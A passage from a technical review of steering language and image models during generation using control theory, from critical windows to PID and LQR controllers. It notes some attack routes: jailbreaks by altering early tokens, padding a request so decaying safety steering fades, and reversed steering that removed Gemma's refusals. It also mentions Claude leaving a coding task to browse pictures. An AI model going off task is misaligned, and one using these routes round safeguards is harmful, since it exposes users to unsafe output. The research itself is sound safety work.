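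The formula assumes that the matrices are known, that pushes do not change them and that only the final state matters. Neural networks are nonlinear, so in practice $A_k$ is a matrix of derivatives along one trajectory, and the result holds only for small pushes. State-space language models such as Mamba are a partial exception because, within a layer, their memory updates linearly once the layer's inputs are fixed. A designer can therefore compute a Gramian along the text. Researchers have done a similar calculation across the layers of transformers.

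### Critical windows

Image generators don't have a single growth factor. At some noise levels a small change determines what the picture will show, while at others the later steps erase it. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, study the few steps during which a feature of the final output appears, known as a critical window. They define these windows with a forward–reverse experiment:

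1. Take a finished output that has the feature, such as a picture of a cat.
2. Undo part of the generation, by adding noise to an image or deleting the last tokens of a text.
3. Let the model finish the output again, and check whether the feature is still there.

Nearly every rerun shows a cat if the tester undoes very little, but cats appear only as often as they normally do if the tester undoes everything. The window lies between these extremes. Suppose a tester takes unsafe answers of 200 tokens and reruns them from partway through. If 95% of the reruns are still unsafe when the first 50 tokens are kept, but only 20% when the first 10 are kept, then most of the commitment to an unsafe answer happened between tokens 10 and 50.

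Li and colleagues prove that such windows appear whenever generation narrows from a larger group of possible outputs to a smaller one, for example from all answers to the unsafe ones. Their proof covers both diffusion and language models and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, whereas some earlier work assumed simple cases such as mixtures of bell curves.

A window shows when the uncontrolled model's outcome is largely decided. A controller can still act after the window, but it will achieve less, because tilting with the same $\beta$ reduces the probability of a bad outcome by a much smaller fraction when that outcome is already almost certain.

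### Guidance pulses and the problem of dose

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether guidance works better in such a window. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) explains the window as a change of stability. At high noise, broad patterns of light and dark fade. Below a critical noise level they grow, and the picture forms around them. In the toy system, the factor would then change from below one to above one during generation. If it is 0.8 for two updates and 1.2 for the next two, a push of 1 moves the final score by 0.92 before all four updates, by 1.44 at the change, and by 1 after all four. A push has the most effect at the change because earlier pushes shrink first and later ones have less time to grow.

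Ambrogioni tested this on EDM2, an image generator trained on the ImageNet photographs, and estimated the critical level as the noise level $\sigma$ at which broad patterns seemed least stable. One set of images received strong guidance towards a requested class only in a narrow band of noise levels around that estimate. Another set received equally strong guidance in a band of the same width around a random level. Each set had 40 images for each of ten classes. In almost every class, the images guided around the estimated critical level matched the requested class better, according to a separate classifier.

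This comparison does not fully match the dose. EDM2's sampler spaces its steps more closely at low noise, so a narrow band around $\sigma = 5$ contains about six times as many steps as an equally wide band around $\sigma = 40$. The random levels were spread evenly from 0.002 to 80, so half of them would be above 40, where only about 12% of the steps fall. If the critical level was well below 40, the critical pulse probably acted on more steps than a typical random pulse and was mainly compared with guidance at very high noise. Ambrogioni warns that equal width does not ensure equal exposure. The experiment is evidence that timing matters, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

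Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, matched the dose by counting steps. They look for moments when two clean images explain the noisy one almost equally well. If the squared distances to the two images are $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the images are otherwise equally likely, the first has weight

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(S_1 - S_2)/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

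in the denoising direction. Suppose $S_1$ is larger by 0.1. At $\sigma = 1$ the weight is 0.49, so the choice is still open. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it is 0.007. Near such a tie, at low noise, a tiny change to the image can turn the denoising direction from one candidate to the other. Their detector changes the image slightly in opposite ways and measures how far the direction turns. It needs extra network evaluations but no knowledge of the training data.

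To test the detector, they guided a small DDPM model towards pictures of aeroplanes and generated 25 images per condition:

| Guidance | Guided steps | Classified as aeroplanes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 3.9 |
| At every step | 250 | 100% | 8.8 |
| In the band chosen by the detector | 10 | 96% | 4.0 |
| In a comparison band | 11 | 4% | 4.1 |

The two bands changed the images by similar amounts on a measure of perceptual difference (0.600 and 0.592), so the ineffective guidance did not fail simply because it was too weak to change them. This similarity is a much better control than equal width in $\sigma$.

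The result is still less general than it looks. The detector's band covers noise levels 30 to 70, and the comparison band covers 180 to 220. The step counts are consistent with DDPM's usual 1,000 levels, with each step moving four levels down toward the clean image. If so, both bands lie in the last quarter of the process, and the experiment does not compare acting early with acting late.

The successful band of steps also comes when the image is almost clean, with noise making up only about 1% to 5% of the variance under DDPM's standard noise schedule. A classifier is easier to use on a clean image but also easier to fool, because guidance can raise its score by adding faint patterns that no person would recognise as an aeroplane. The 96% is therefore convincing only if an independent judge agrees.

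The detector was less dependable on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a larger generator that works from text prompts. Over 30 runs, the rank correlation between its signal and the perceptual effect of a disturbance averaged 0.58 in the expected direction, but the correlation was reversed for one of the six prompts. In a separate demonstration on this model, Sakamoto and Sakamoto switched the prompt at the point where their signal rose most steeply. When the prompt changed from a golden retriever to a volcanic eruption, the picture still showed the dog, with lava-like elements added. In the opposite order, the volcano remained and gained features of a dog. A safety prompt introduced after this point might therefore add details to a harmful picture without replacing its subject.

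### Do later denoising steps make steering safer?

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) describe in more detail what each stage determines. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. These networks break activations into features that a person can often recognise. From the features active during the first denoising step, they could predict roughly where objects would end up, with an average overlap of 0.26 between predicted and actual outlines (1 would be perfect). Stable Diffusion's own estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable at that stage.

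They then changed the features during each of three stages of generation. In roughly the first 40% of the process, strengthening "book" in one quarter of the image and suppressing it elsewhere moved the book there. In the next 40%, the same method could no longer move objects, although it sometimes changed one in place, turning a teacup into a book. Changing features for a cartoon or painted style rearranged the scene in the first stage without giving it the style, but changed the style in the middle stage without rearranging the scene. In the last fifth, both kinds of change affected only fine texture.

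Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*. They also steer with sparse autoencoders, and report that acting at "later diffusion timesteps" has stronger safety effects. If both findings were about when to act, a designer would have to choose between them.

They are probably about different things. Xue and colleagues also write that images often become safer at later timesteps without any intervention, so "timestep" there can't mean the time of intervention. Their best example uses a steering strength of 0.6 and "50 steps", while most of their other runs used 20 to 30, which suggests that they varied the total number of denoising steps. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they write in the limitations section that they do not trace the effect to particular timesteps.

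| Study | What it varied | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stage at which features change | Layout and style | Layout early, style in the middle, texture at the end |
| Xue and colleagues | "Timestep", probably the total number of steps | Content of example pictures | Later, or more, is safer |
| Ambrogioni | Noise level of a guidance pulse | Match to the requested class | The estimated critical level beats a random one |
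| Sakamoto and Sakamoto | Which of two late bands has guidance | Share classified as aeroplanes | The band nearer the clean image works |

The aeroplane result is harder to reconcile with the concept study, since it changes the apparent subject of an image at a stage when Tinaz and colleagues could change only texture. The aeroplane images are tiny (32 by 32 pixels), and classifier guidance acts on the image itself, while the concept study altered one block in the middle of the network. Other connections can carry information around that block, so late changes may have failed there partly because the block was a weak place to intervene. Even so, the concept study and the prompt switch both indicate that a controller should act early if it has to remove a person or a weapon. One that only needs to turn realistic gore into a cartoon could wait until the middle of generation.

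### Early tokens and decaying schedules

Text also has critical windows, and many come early. Li and colleagues cite work in which changing the first few tokens of an answer was enough to jailbreak Llama models. This is a reason to steer hard at the start and then reduce the strength. The optimal schedule in the toy system does this, with each push smaller than the one before by a factor of 1.2.

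A decaying schedule also interferes less with most of the text. Suppose a controller subtracts 2 from the logits of dangerous words throughout a 200-token answer. Its squared effort is $200 \times 2^2 = 800$ for each dangerous word. If the subtraction starts at 2 and decays smoothly, halving every ten tokens, the total is about 31.

The decay that produces this saving also weakens protection later in the answer. In the earlier example of cleaning a sink, subtracting 2 from the logit of "bleach" cut its probability from 9% to about 1%. If the answer opens with harmless tips and first mentions vinegar at token 43, the subtraction has decayed to 0.1 by then, and the probability of "bleach" is still 8.2%. A constant subtraction would work as well at token 43 as at token 1.

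Critical windows can also occur late in a response. Li and colleagues tested three language models on seven sets of mathematics and reasoning problems and found that these windows often coincide with reasoning mistakes, which can come well after the opening. They also mention a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude stopped in the middle of a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone. An attacker who knows that steering fades could ask for a long, harmless introduction before the dangerous part.

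A decaying schedule therefore works best for harms that depend on the model's first reaction, such as agreeing to a request it should refuse. The forward–reverse experiment can show whether a harm is of this kind. If deleting everything after token 20 rarely changes the outcome, the decay can be fast. If the window varies between answers, no fixed schedule fits well, but a controller that measures harm at each token could apply the push when the danger appears.

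### Which layers carry a push to the output

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) tests the Gramian calculation for layers almost directly. Nettasinghe and Joseph treat each layer of GPT-2 as a time step and the last token's activations as the state. They hold the other tokens fixed and compute how a small change in the state at one layer alters the state at the next. They keep only 32 directions, one of which represents the concept to be steered, such as toxicity. Most of the others are directions into which pushes at earlier layers spread.

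Multiplying the resulting small matrices predicts each layer's gain, which is how far a push at that layer moves the concept's score at the end of the network. The researchers checked these predictions by adding small pushes at every layer of the full model and measuring the result. Across ten tasks, including toxicity and hate speech, the predicted and measured gains for GPT-2-large had rank correlations of at least 0.99 in every case they plotted. The correlations were lower for smaller versions of the model, averaging 0.77 for the smallest and 0.81 for the middle one.

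The best layer depended on the task. Some gains rose steadily towards the end of the network, while others had a broad plateau in the middle and later layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph then set each push in proportion to its predicted gain, using the same formula as in the toy system, and measured the effort needed to produce a given change in the full model. Equal pushes at all layers often took two to five times as much effort as these proportional pushes. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much, and pushing only at a badly chosen early layer could take far more.

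These ratios are consistent with gains concentrated in a minority of the layers. In a linear model with $n$ layers, equal pushes cost

$$\frac{n\sum_k g_k^2}{\big(\sum_k g_k\big)^2}$$

times the minimum. If a fraction $f$ of the layers have equal gains and the rest have none, this is $1/f$, so a ratio of two to five is what a designer would see if between a half and a fifth of the layers did all the work.

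The experiment supports a linear model for small pushes within one pass through the network. The score measures how far the final activations point along the concept's direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the text becomes safer. The predictions are averages over many prompts, and an unusual prompt could have different gains. The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from three models in one family, and even the large version of GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

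Another difficulty is deciding how heavily to penalize a push at each layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph apply the same penalty to a push of a given length at every layer, but the length of the activations varies between layers. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, measured these lengths in a version of the language model Qwen2.5 and found that they grew rapidly in the early layers and increased greatly again near the output. A push of fixed length is therefore larger relative to the activations in an early layer. In the toy system, suppose the typical state were twice as large at step 3 as at step 0. A push equal to 1% of the typical state's size at the step where it is applied would then have slightly more effect at step 3 ($2 \times 1$) than at step 0 ($1 \times 1.73$), which would reverse the preferred order.

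Dang and Ngo instead average the activations for 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts at each layer, and project both averages onto one common direction. They steer only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. For example, they would steer a layer with values of +3 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, but not a layer with +5 and +2. In Qwen2.5, the two groups overlapped near zero in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle and moved somewhat closer together towards the end.

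The rule adds little computation, since it needs only averages that most steering methods already compute. It makes most sense for the paper's own method, which rotates activations about zero. For a controller that adds a vector, the sign matters less than the distance between the groups, and +5 and +2 are as far apart as +1.5 and −1.5. The paper's tests also measured how well steering could make models comply with harmful requests, so the high success rates are evidence of control, not safety. Because the method combines the layer rule with a new form of rotation, the comparison with earlier methods does not show how much the layer rule contributed.

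More fundamentally, the rule picks layers where harm is easy to detect, and these may not be the layers the Gramian identifies, where a push has a large effect on the output. For example, a late layer may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones very clearly but have too few layers after it for a push to change much.

Xue and colleagues compared steering at three places in the image generator FLUX.1: the text encoder that reads the prompt, a block where text and image data meet, and a block near the output. They trained the autoencoders on six kinds of harm, then used a few more examples to adapt them to sexual content. Two automatic classifiers checked ten images per prompt across all seven kinds of harm.

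| Where steering acts | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 56.0% |
| Block where text and image meet | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Block near the output | 24.4% | 60.1% |

The middle position was the best of the three. It made individual images safer but did not reduce the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image in ten tries, so it would make almost no difference to an attacker who can generate ten images per prompt. The full method, which ranks positions and types of steering before training, did better on both measures, at 11.5% for individual images and 38.0% for prompts.

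### Cheap early pushes and late detection

If small changes grow, as in the toy system, the controller should act as early as it can. But the evidence of harm also grows with time. After five tokens or two denoising steps, a detector may have little evidence, and a controller that acts then also has to steer many harmless generations.

The table illustrates this with the toy system. The example assumes that 5% of generations would reach a harmful score of 2.07 without intervention, and that the detector catches all of them but also flags some harmless ones. The false-alarm rates are invented and fall as the output takes shape. At step 0 the controller has no useful reading, so it acts on every generation. Each row assumes the controller starts at that step and uses the best pushes from then on.

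| First step of action | Effort for each generation pushed | False-alarm rate | Average effort over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 100% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 20% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 5% | 0.046 |
| 3 | 1.153 | 1% | 0.069 |

The best time to start is step 2, even though a push there has less effect than one at step 0. If harm were more common, or the detector were better at the start, the best time would be earlier. A limit on the size of each push could also rule out waiting. For example, if each push is limited to 0.5, a controller that starts at step 3 cannot make the push of 1.07 it needs.

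The controller can also combine the two approaches. If it applies a push of 0.07 to every generation at step 0 and acts on the detector's alarms from step 2, the average effort falls from 0.046 to 0.041.

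## Setting the strength by feedback

A well-timed push can still be the wrong size, because prompts differ in how much steering they need. Suppose a controller tries to hold a harm score at a setpoint, and let $e_k$ be the error, meaning how far the score is above the setpoint after $k$ steps. Take the system

$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + 0.1 - u_k$$

At each step, the model keeps 80% of the error, the prompt adds 0.1, and the controller subtracts $u_k$. Without control, the error settles at 0.5, where the 20% lost at each step equals the 0.1 the prompt adds.

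A fixed push of 0.1 removes this error exactly. But with a provocative prompt that adds 0.2 per step, the same push leaves the score 0.5 above the setpoint. With a mild prompt that adds 0.05, it drives the score 0.25 below the setpoint and distorts an answer that needed little correction.

In real models, the better fixed strength can also depend on the behaviour being steered. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tried two fixed strengths on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increased the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected from 2% to 22% in a test about short-term rewards. In a test of overriding refusals, the same change lowered that share from 93% to 69%. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, point out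 for robot models that a fixed vector is applied regardless of whether the feature is already at the desired strength.

### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

A feedback controller computes each push from the measured error. The most common kind in industry is the PID controller, named after its three terms:

$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\sum_{j<k} e_j + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_p$, responds to the present error. With $K_p = 0.3$ and no other terms, the error follows $e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + 0.1$ and settles at 0.2. Some error always remains because the prompt keeps adding 0.1, and a proportional controller applies no correction when the error is zero. A higher gain leaves less error, but at a gain of 1.8 the score swings back and forth indefinitely, and above 1.8 the swings grow.

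The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the error is zero. At that point, the sum alone supplies the push of 0.1 that cancels the prompt's effect. The controller therefore arrives at the right push for each prompt without anyone measuring how provocative the prompt is.

| Controller | Mild prompt (adds 0.05) | Average prompt (adds 0.1) | Provocative prompt (adds 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
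| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed push of 0.1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proportional, gain 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Proportional and integral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the errors after the system has settled, which takes time. With $K_i = 0.1$ and a starting error of 0.5, the average prompt's error passes zero at the sixth step, reaches −0.04 at the eighth and then fades. The error overshoots because the sum built up while the error was positive and takes several steps to shrink.

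The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. When the error falls quickly, the term reduces the push, which often prevents overshoot. In this system, however, $K_d = 0.1$ deepens the overshoot from −0.04 to −0.05, because the term weakens the early correction and the integral grows larger before the error reaches zero. A designer should test whether the term helps before including it.

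### PID Steering and its precomputed vectors

Nguyen and colleagues presented PID Steering at the ICLR conference in 2026. They apply the formula across layers, with the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts as the error. At layer $k$, the steering vector is

$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

where $r(k)$ is the average for the desired group minus the average for the undesired group. In the sequential version, they recompute the undesired group's activations at each layer with the earlier pushes already in place.

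They interpret older methods such as Activation Addition as proportional control, since those methods add a multiple of $r(k)$. This would explain why some of the difference between the groups survives to the last layer. In their plots of the error in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and in an untrained 150-layer network, proportional control left a persistent error. The integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

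The gain over the best earlier method was smaller in a test on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. PID Steering lowered the share of toxic continuations on Llama3-8B from 5.80% to 0.72%, while the sequential version of Mean-AcT, which uses only the proportional term, lowered it to 1.21%. On Gemma2-2B, the share fell from 4.17% to 0.51% with PID Steering and 0.68% with Mean-AcT. The two methods' reported spreads between runs overlap on both models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, fell by 0.8 points on Llama3-8B and 1.8 on Gemma2-2B.

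Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering computes its vectors offline. Its integral term therefore corrects the average error of the training prompts and cannot respond to the error of the current prompt. In the toy system, this amounts to running the full controller on the average prompt, recording its pushes and replaying them for every prompt. The pushes settle at 0.1 and give the errors in the "fixed push" row of the table.

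To test what live measurement adds, Skifstad and colleagues built an online PID controller that measures the current activations. On Qwen-2.5-14B, toxicity was 3.3% without steering, 3.5% with PID Steering, and 0.6% with the online controller. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.70% and 0.66%.

Online feedback can also do more damage. On Llama-3.2-1B, the online controller met its setpoint and almost eliminated toxic output, but it raised perplexity, which it was not measuring, from 9 to 192. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and a value of 192 suggests gibberish.

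Live measurement matters more when the situation changes during the task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At every time step, their PID controller compared the arm's height with a target of twice its starting height and adjusted the activations. The unsteered robot completed 71.4% of its tasks. Strong fixed steering cut this to as little as 1.8%, and in one example drove the arm into the top of a microwave. PID control kept success close to the unsteered level, partly because the steering strength was capped. A controller trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for both height and task success reached 73.9%.

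### The linear quadratic regulator

A PID controller's gains come from trial and error, and its formula does not account for how later steps will change a push. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) computes its gains from a linear model of the system, minimising squared error plus squared effort.

Take the growing risk score from earlier sections, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, starting at 1 and running for four steps. Give the final score and the effort equal weight:

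$$J = x_4^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{3} u_k^2$$

The calculation starts from the end. At the last step the controller chooses $u$ to minimise $(1.2x + u)^2 + u^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -0.6\,x$, which leaves a cost of $0.72\,x^2$. At the step before, the controller therefore minimises $0.72\,(1.2x + u)^2 + u^2$, which gives $u = -0.50\,x$ and a cost of $0.60\,x^2$. In general, if the cost from the next step onwards is $S x^2$, the gain and the new cost factor are

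$$K = \frac{1.2\,S}{S + 1}, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.44\,S}{S + 1}$$

This backward calculation is called the Riccati recursion. It gives gains of 0.42, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60:

| Step | Gain | Score before the push | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.24 |

The final score is 0.24, compared with 2.07 without control. The pushes shrink by a factor of 1.2 per step, as in the minimum-effort schedule of the previous section, even though the gains rise. The controller does not bring the score all the way to zero because, with these weights, the extra effort would outweigh the benefit.

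Each push is a gain times the measured score, so the controller adjusts when the score differs from what was expected. If the score starts at 1.1, it ends at 0.27 with feedback, whereas replaying the four pushes in the table would leave it at 0.45.

### Activation-LQR

Activation-LQR (Skifstad et al., ICML 2026) applies this method to the layers of a language model. To reduce toxicity, it uses the usual difference between average activations, measured at the last token of benign and toxic prompts. At layer $k$, this difference has length $\mu_k$ and direction $v_k$, a unit vector pointing from toxic to benign. The measured output is $v_k^\top z_k$, how far the current activations $z_k$ extend in the benign direction.

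The target at each layer is $\lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses $\lambda$. Scaling by $\mu_k$ adjusts the target for differences in activation length between layers.

The matrix that replaces the factor 1.2 is the layer's Jacobian $A_k$. It lists how much each number leaving the layer changes when each number entering it changes slightly. Skifstad and colleagues compute it at the average activations of the benign prompts and run the Riccati recursion in matrix form:

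$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k$$

$$S_k = A_k^\top\big[S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\big]A_k + Q_k$$

$Q_k$ and $R_k$ are the weights on error and effort. With single numbers, $R_k = 1$ and $Q_k = 0$, these are the toy formulas. The push at each layer is

$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

The push is the target minus the measurement, multiplied by the vector $K_k v_k$. This vector need not point along $v_k$, because the recursion gives a direction that later layers will carry towards the target with little control effort.

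Computing Jacobians for every new token would be far too slow, so the controller computes the gains once and reuses them for all prompts. It is still closed loop because it measures $z_k$ at every layer and token. In PID terms, it is a proportional controller with a separate gain for each layer and no integral term to remove a persistent error.

Anyone using this law for safety should first check two of its features. First, it is symmetric, so if an answer is already more benign than the target, the controller pushes it back towards toxicity. Replacing a negative difference with zero would prevent this. Second, the target is measured from zero, although the toxic average may lie elsewhere. If toxic prompts averaged 3 and benign ones 5 along $v_k$, then $\mu_k = 2$, and $\lambda = 1$ would put the target at 2, on the toxic side of both averages. Toxicity fell at every setting that Skifstad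 and colleagues report, so this probably did not happen in their tests.

### Are the layers close enough to linear?

Reusing the gains is justified only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever the prompt. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians per layer and comparing them in pairs. Their similarity score, from 0 to 1, is based on the few directions in which each Jacobian has its strongest effect. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Even when the prompts were all about clouds, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers.

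The score can also be high when two Jacobians differ in ways that matter to a controller. It compares the directions in which changes leave a layer, but not the incoming changes that produce them. It also doesn't measure overall size, so two Jacobians would score 1 even if one were twice the other.

In the toy system, if the true growth factor is 1.4 and the designer uses the gains for 1.2, the final score is 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the correct gains. Replaying the fixed pushes would have given 1.34, so feedback halves the score even with the wrong gains.

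Something similar may explain why Activation-LQR works despite the modest similarity in the middle layers. When Skifstad and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts, the linear approximation became less accurate, but the controller still tracked its reference activations stably. They also derived a bound on the tracking error that depends on how nonlinear the layers are.

### What Activation-LQR achieves and costs

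Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity over five runs of 1,000 prompts. Each cell shows the value without steering before the arrow and the value with Activation-LQR after it.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 | 66.5% → 65.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
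| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4% → 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 82.5% → 82.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, 0.12% means about six toxic continuations in 5,000, compared with 257 without steering. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, toxicity fell only from 5.64% to 1.12%. The paper describes the reductions as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold across all models, but the reductions in its tables range from fivefold on the 70B model to more than a hundredfold on the smallest.

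Part of the rise in perplexity may be harmless. Perplexity is computed over the prompt and the continuation together, and a polite continuation of a profane prompt is less predictable than a rude one. This effect can hardly account for the jump to 22 on Qwen-2.5-3B, which Skifstad and colleagues could not explain.

Steering towards truthful answers had a clearer downside. The test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, as a percentage, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

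| Model | No steering | Online PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 (64.7) | 63.0 (64.4) | 63.6 (65.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 (78.8) | 61.5 (75.9) | 76.3 (71.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 (82.8) | 78.5 (79.2) | 84.7 (75.4) |

On Qwen2.5-32B, Activation-LQR raised the truthfulness score by 29 points but lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points. The model lost about one in eleven of its correct MMLU answers, which makes it less truthful in an important sense. The truthfulness gain could also be smaller on unfamiliar questions, because the steering direction came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which uses the same questions as the test.

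Whether the optimal-control calculation improves on online PID is less certain. At the same $\lambda$, the PID controller removed more toxicity, because LQR also penalizes effort and so stops further from the target. The table below gives a fairer comparison on a harder set of highly toxic prompts, using settings at which both methods leave similar toxicity. The figure in brackets is the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which drops when a model repeats itself.

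| Model | No steering | Online PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.7% (0.66) | 1.0% (0.40) | 0.8% (0.48) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2% (0.62) | 0.4% (0.58) | 1.0% (0.56) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.0% (0.63) | 4.7% (0.58) | 4.2% (0.63) |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7% (0.69) | 2.7% (0.54) | 1.3% (0.55) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7% (0.65) | 1.0% (0.63) | 1.5% (0.56) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.3% (0.76) | 0.0% (0.67) | 0.0% (0.76) |

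LQR does better than PID on the Llama and Qwen models, while PID does better on both Gemma models. The diversity score can mislead because random words are diverse too. In the main toxicity test, the online PID controller's output on Qwen-2.5-3B was more varied than the original model's and had a perplexity of 376. Skifstad and colleagues called the method's results state of the art in the preprint but left this phrase out of the ICML abstract.

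Activation-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and its gain matrices took up 2 gigabytes of memory on top of the model's 9.6. Much of this overhead looks avoidable, because the control law uses $K_k$ only through the product $K_k v_k$, which never changes. Storing that one vector per layer would take about half a megabyte and replace each matrix multiplication with a scaled addition. The Jacobians would still take a lot of computation in advance, and for Llama-3.1-70B they required another 28 gigabytes of memory.

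Skifstad and colleagues also reversed the target to make models stop refusing harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but the attack success rate reached only 14%, since most answers neither refused nor gave the harmful content. Steering every token instead of only the last raised the success rate to 77%. The controller had moved the feature it measured almost as intended, but whether the model gave the harmful content also depended on something else. A safety controller that raises a "refusal" feature could similarly fail by producing words of refusal around a harmful answer.

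### Choosing which tokens to steer

Feedback can also determine how often to push. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the size of the push fixed and gives each method the same budget, the average share of tokens it may steer. Any difference in the results comes from which tokens each method chooses.

Their simpler method, CFP, steers a token if its activations point less than a set amount in the desired direction. It has no memory, so it treats a brief dip like the start of a long drift. Their feedback method, CLABS, steers each token with probability

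$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\,e_t + \kappa_i\,\bar e_t$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is the present shortfall in alignment, in standard deviations, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average that mostly reflects the last five tokens. The designer tunes $p_0$ on separate prompts until the method meets its budget. Because the budget is an average, a difficult answer can receive more steering than an easy one.

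Old errors fade from the running average, so it cannot remove a persistent error completely. In the toy system at the start of this section, adding this average with a gain of 0.2 to the proportional term with a gain of 0.3 leaves an error of $0.1/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.14$. A true integral would leave no error, but it could carry a large correction into text that no longer needs it.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested steering for toxicity, fear and sadness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At every budget, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than the other budgeted methods. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of steering random tokens. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens with CLABS gave 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

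They also checked whether Gemma could still follow ordinary instructions while a controller steered it away from toxicity. Two language models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared its answers with unsteered ones.

| Tokens steered | Preferred to unsteered (GPT-5-mini, Sonnet) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0 |
| All | 43%, 45% | 41.2 |
| Half, at random | 50%, 52% | 30.2 |
| Half, where the next token is most uncertain | 54%, 54% | 28.1 |
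| Half, chosen by CFP | 57%, 56% | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56%, 56% | 23.9 |

Choosing the tokens well avoided most of the damage that steering every token caused. The memory term contributed less than the paper's emphasis suggests. In a separate test at the same budget, random steering lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, the proportional term alone by 0.21 and the full controller by 0.24. The proportional term, which responds to the current token, therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement over random steering.

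This is unsurprising given the chosen gains. With $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$, a steady shortfall of 0.3 raises the steering probability by 36 percentage points, while a shortfall of the same size that changes sign at every token raises it by 31 points at its peaks. CFP needs no memory and only one threshold, so it is a sensible first choice unless the budget is very tight.

Both models were base versions, not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The push also has a fixed size, so the most CLABS can do against a strong attack is steer every token.

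### A limit on strength

The damage from oversteering suggests setting a ceiling on the push, based on what the model can absorb. In-Distribution Steering, the method that Vogels and colleagues propose, records activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. It then chooses the largest strength that keeps the steered activations within the normal range of that group:

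$$\max\ \alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad d(z + \alpha v) \le \epsilon$$

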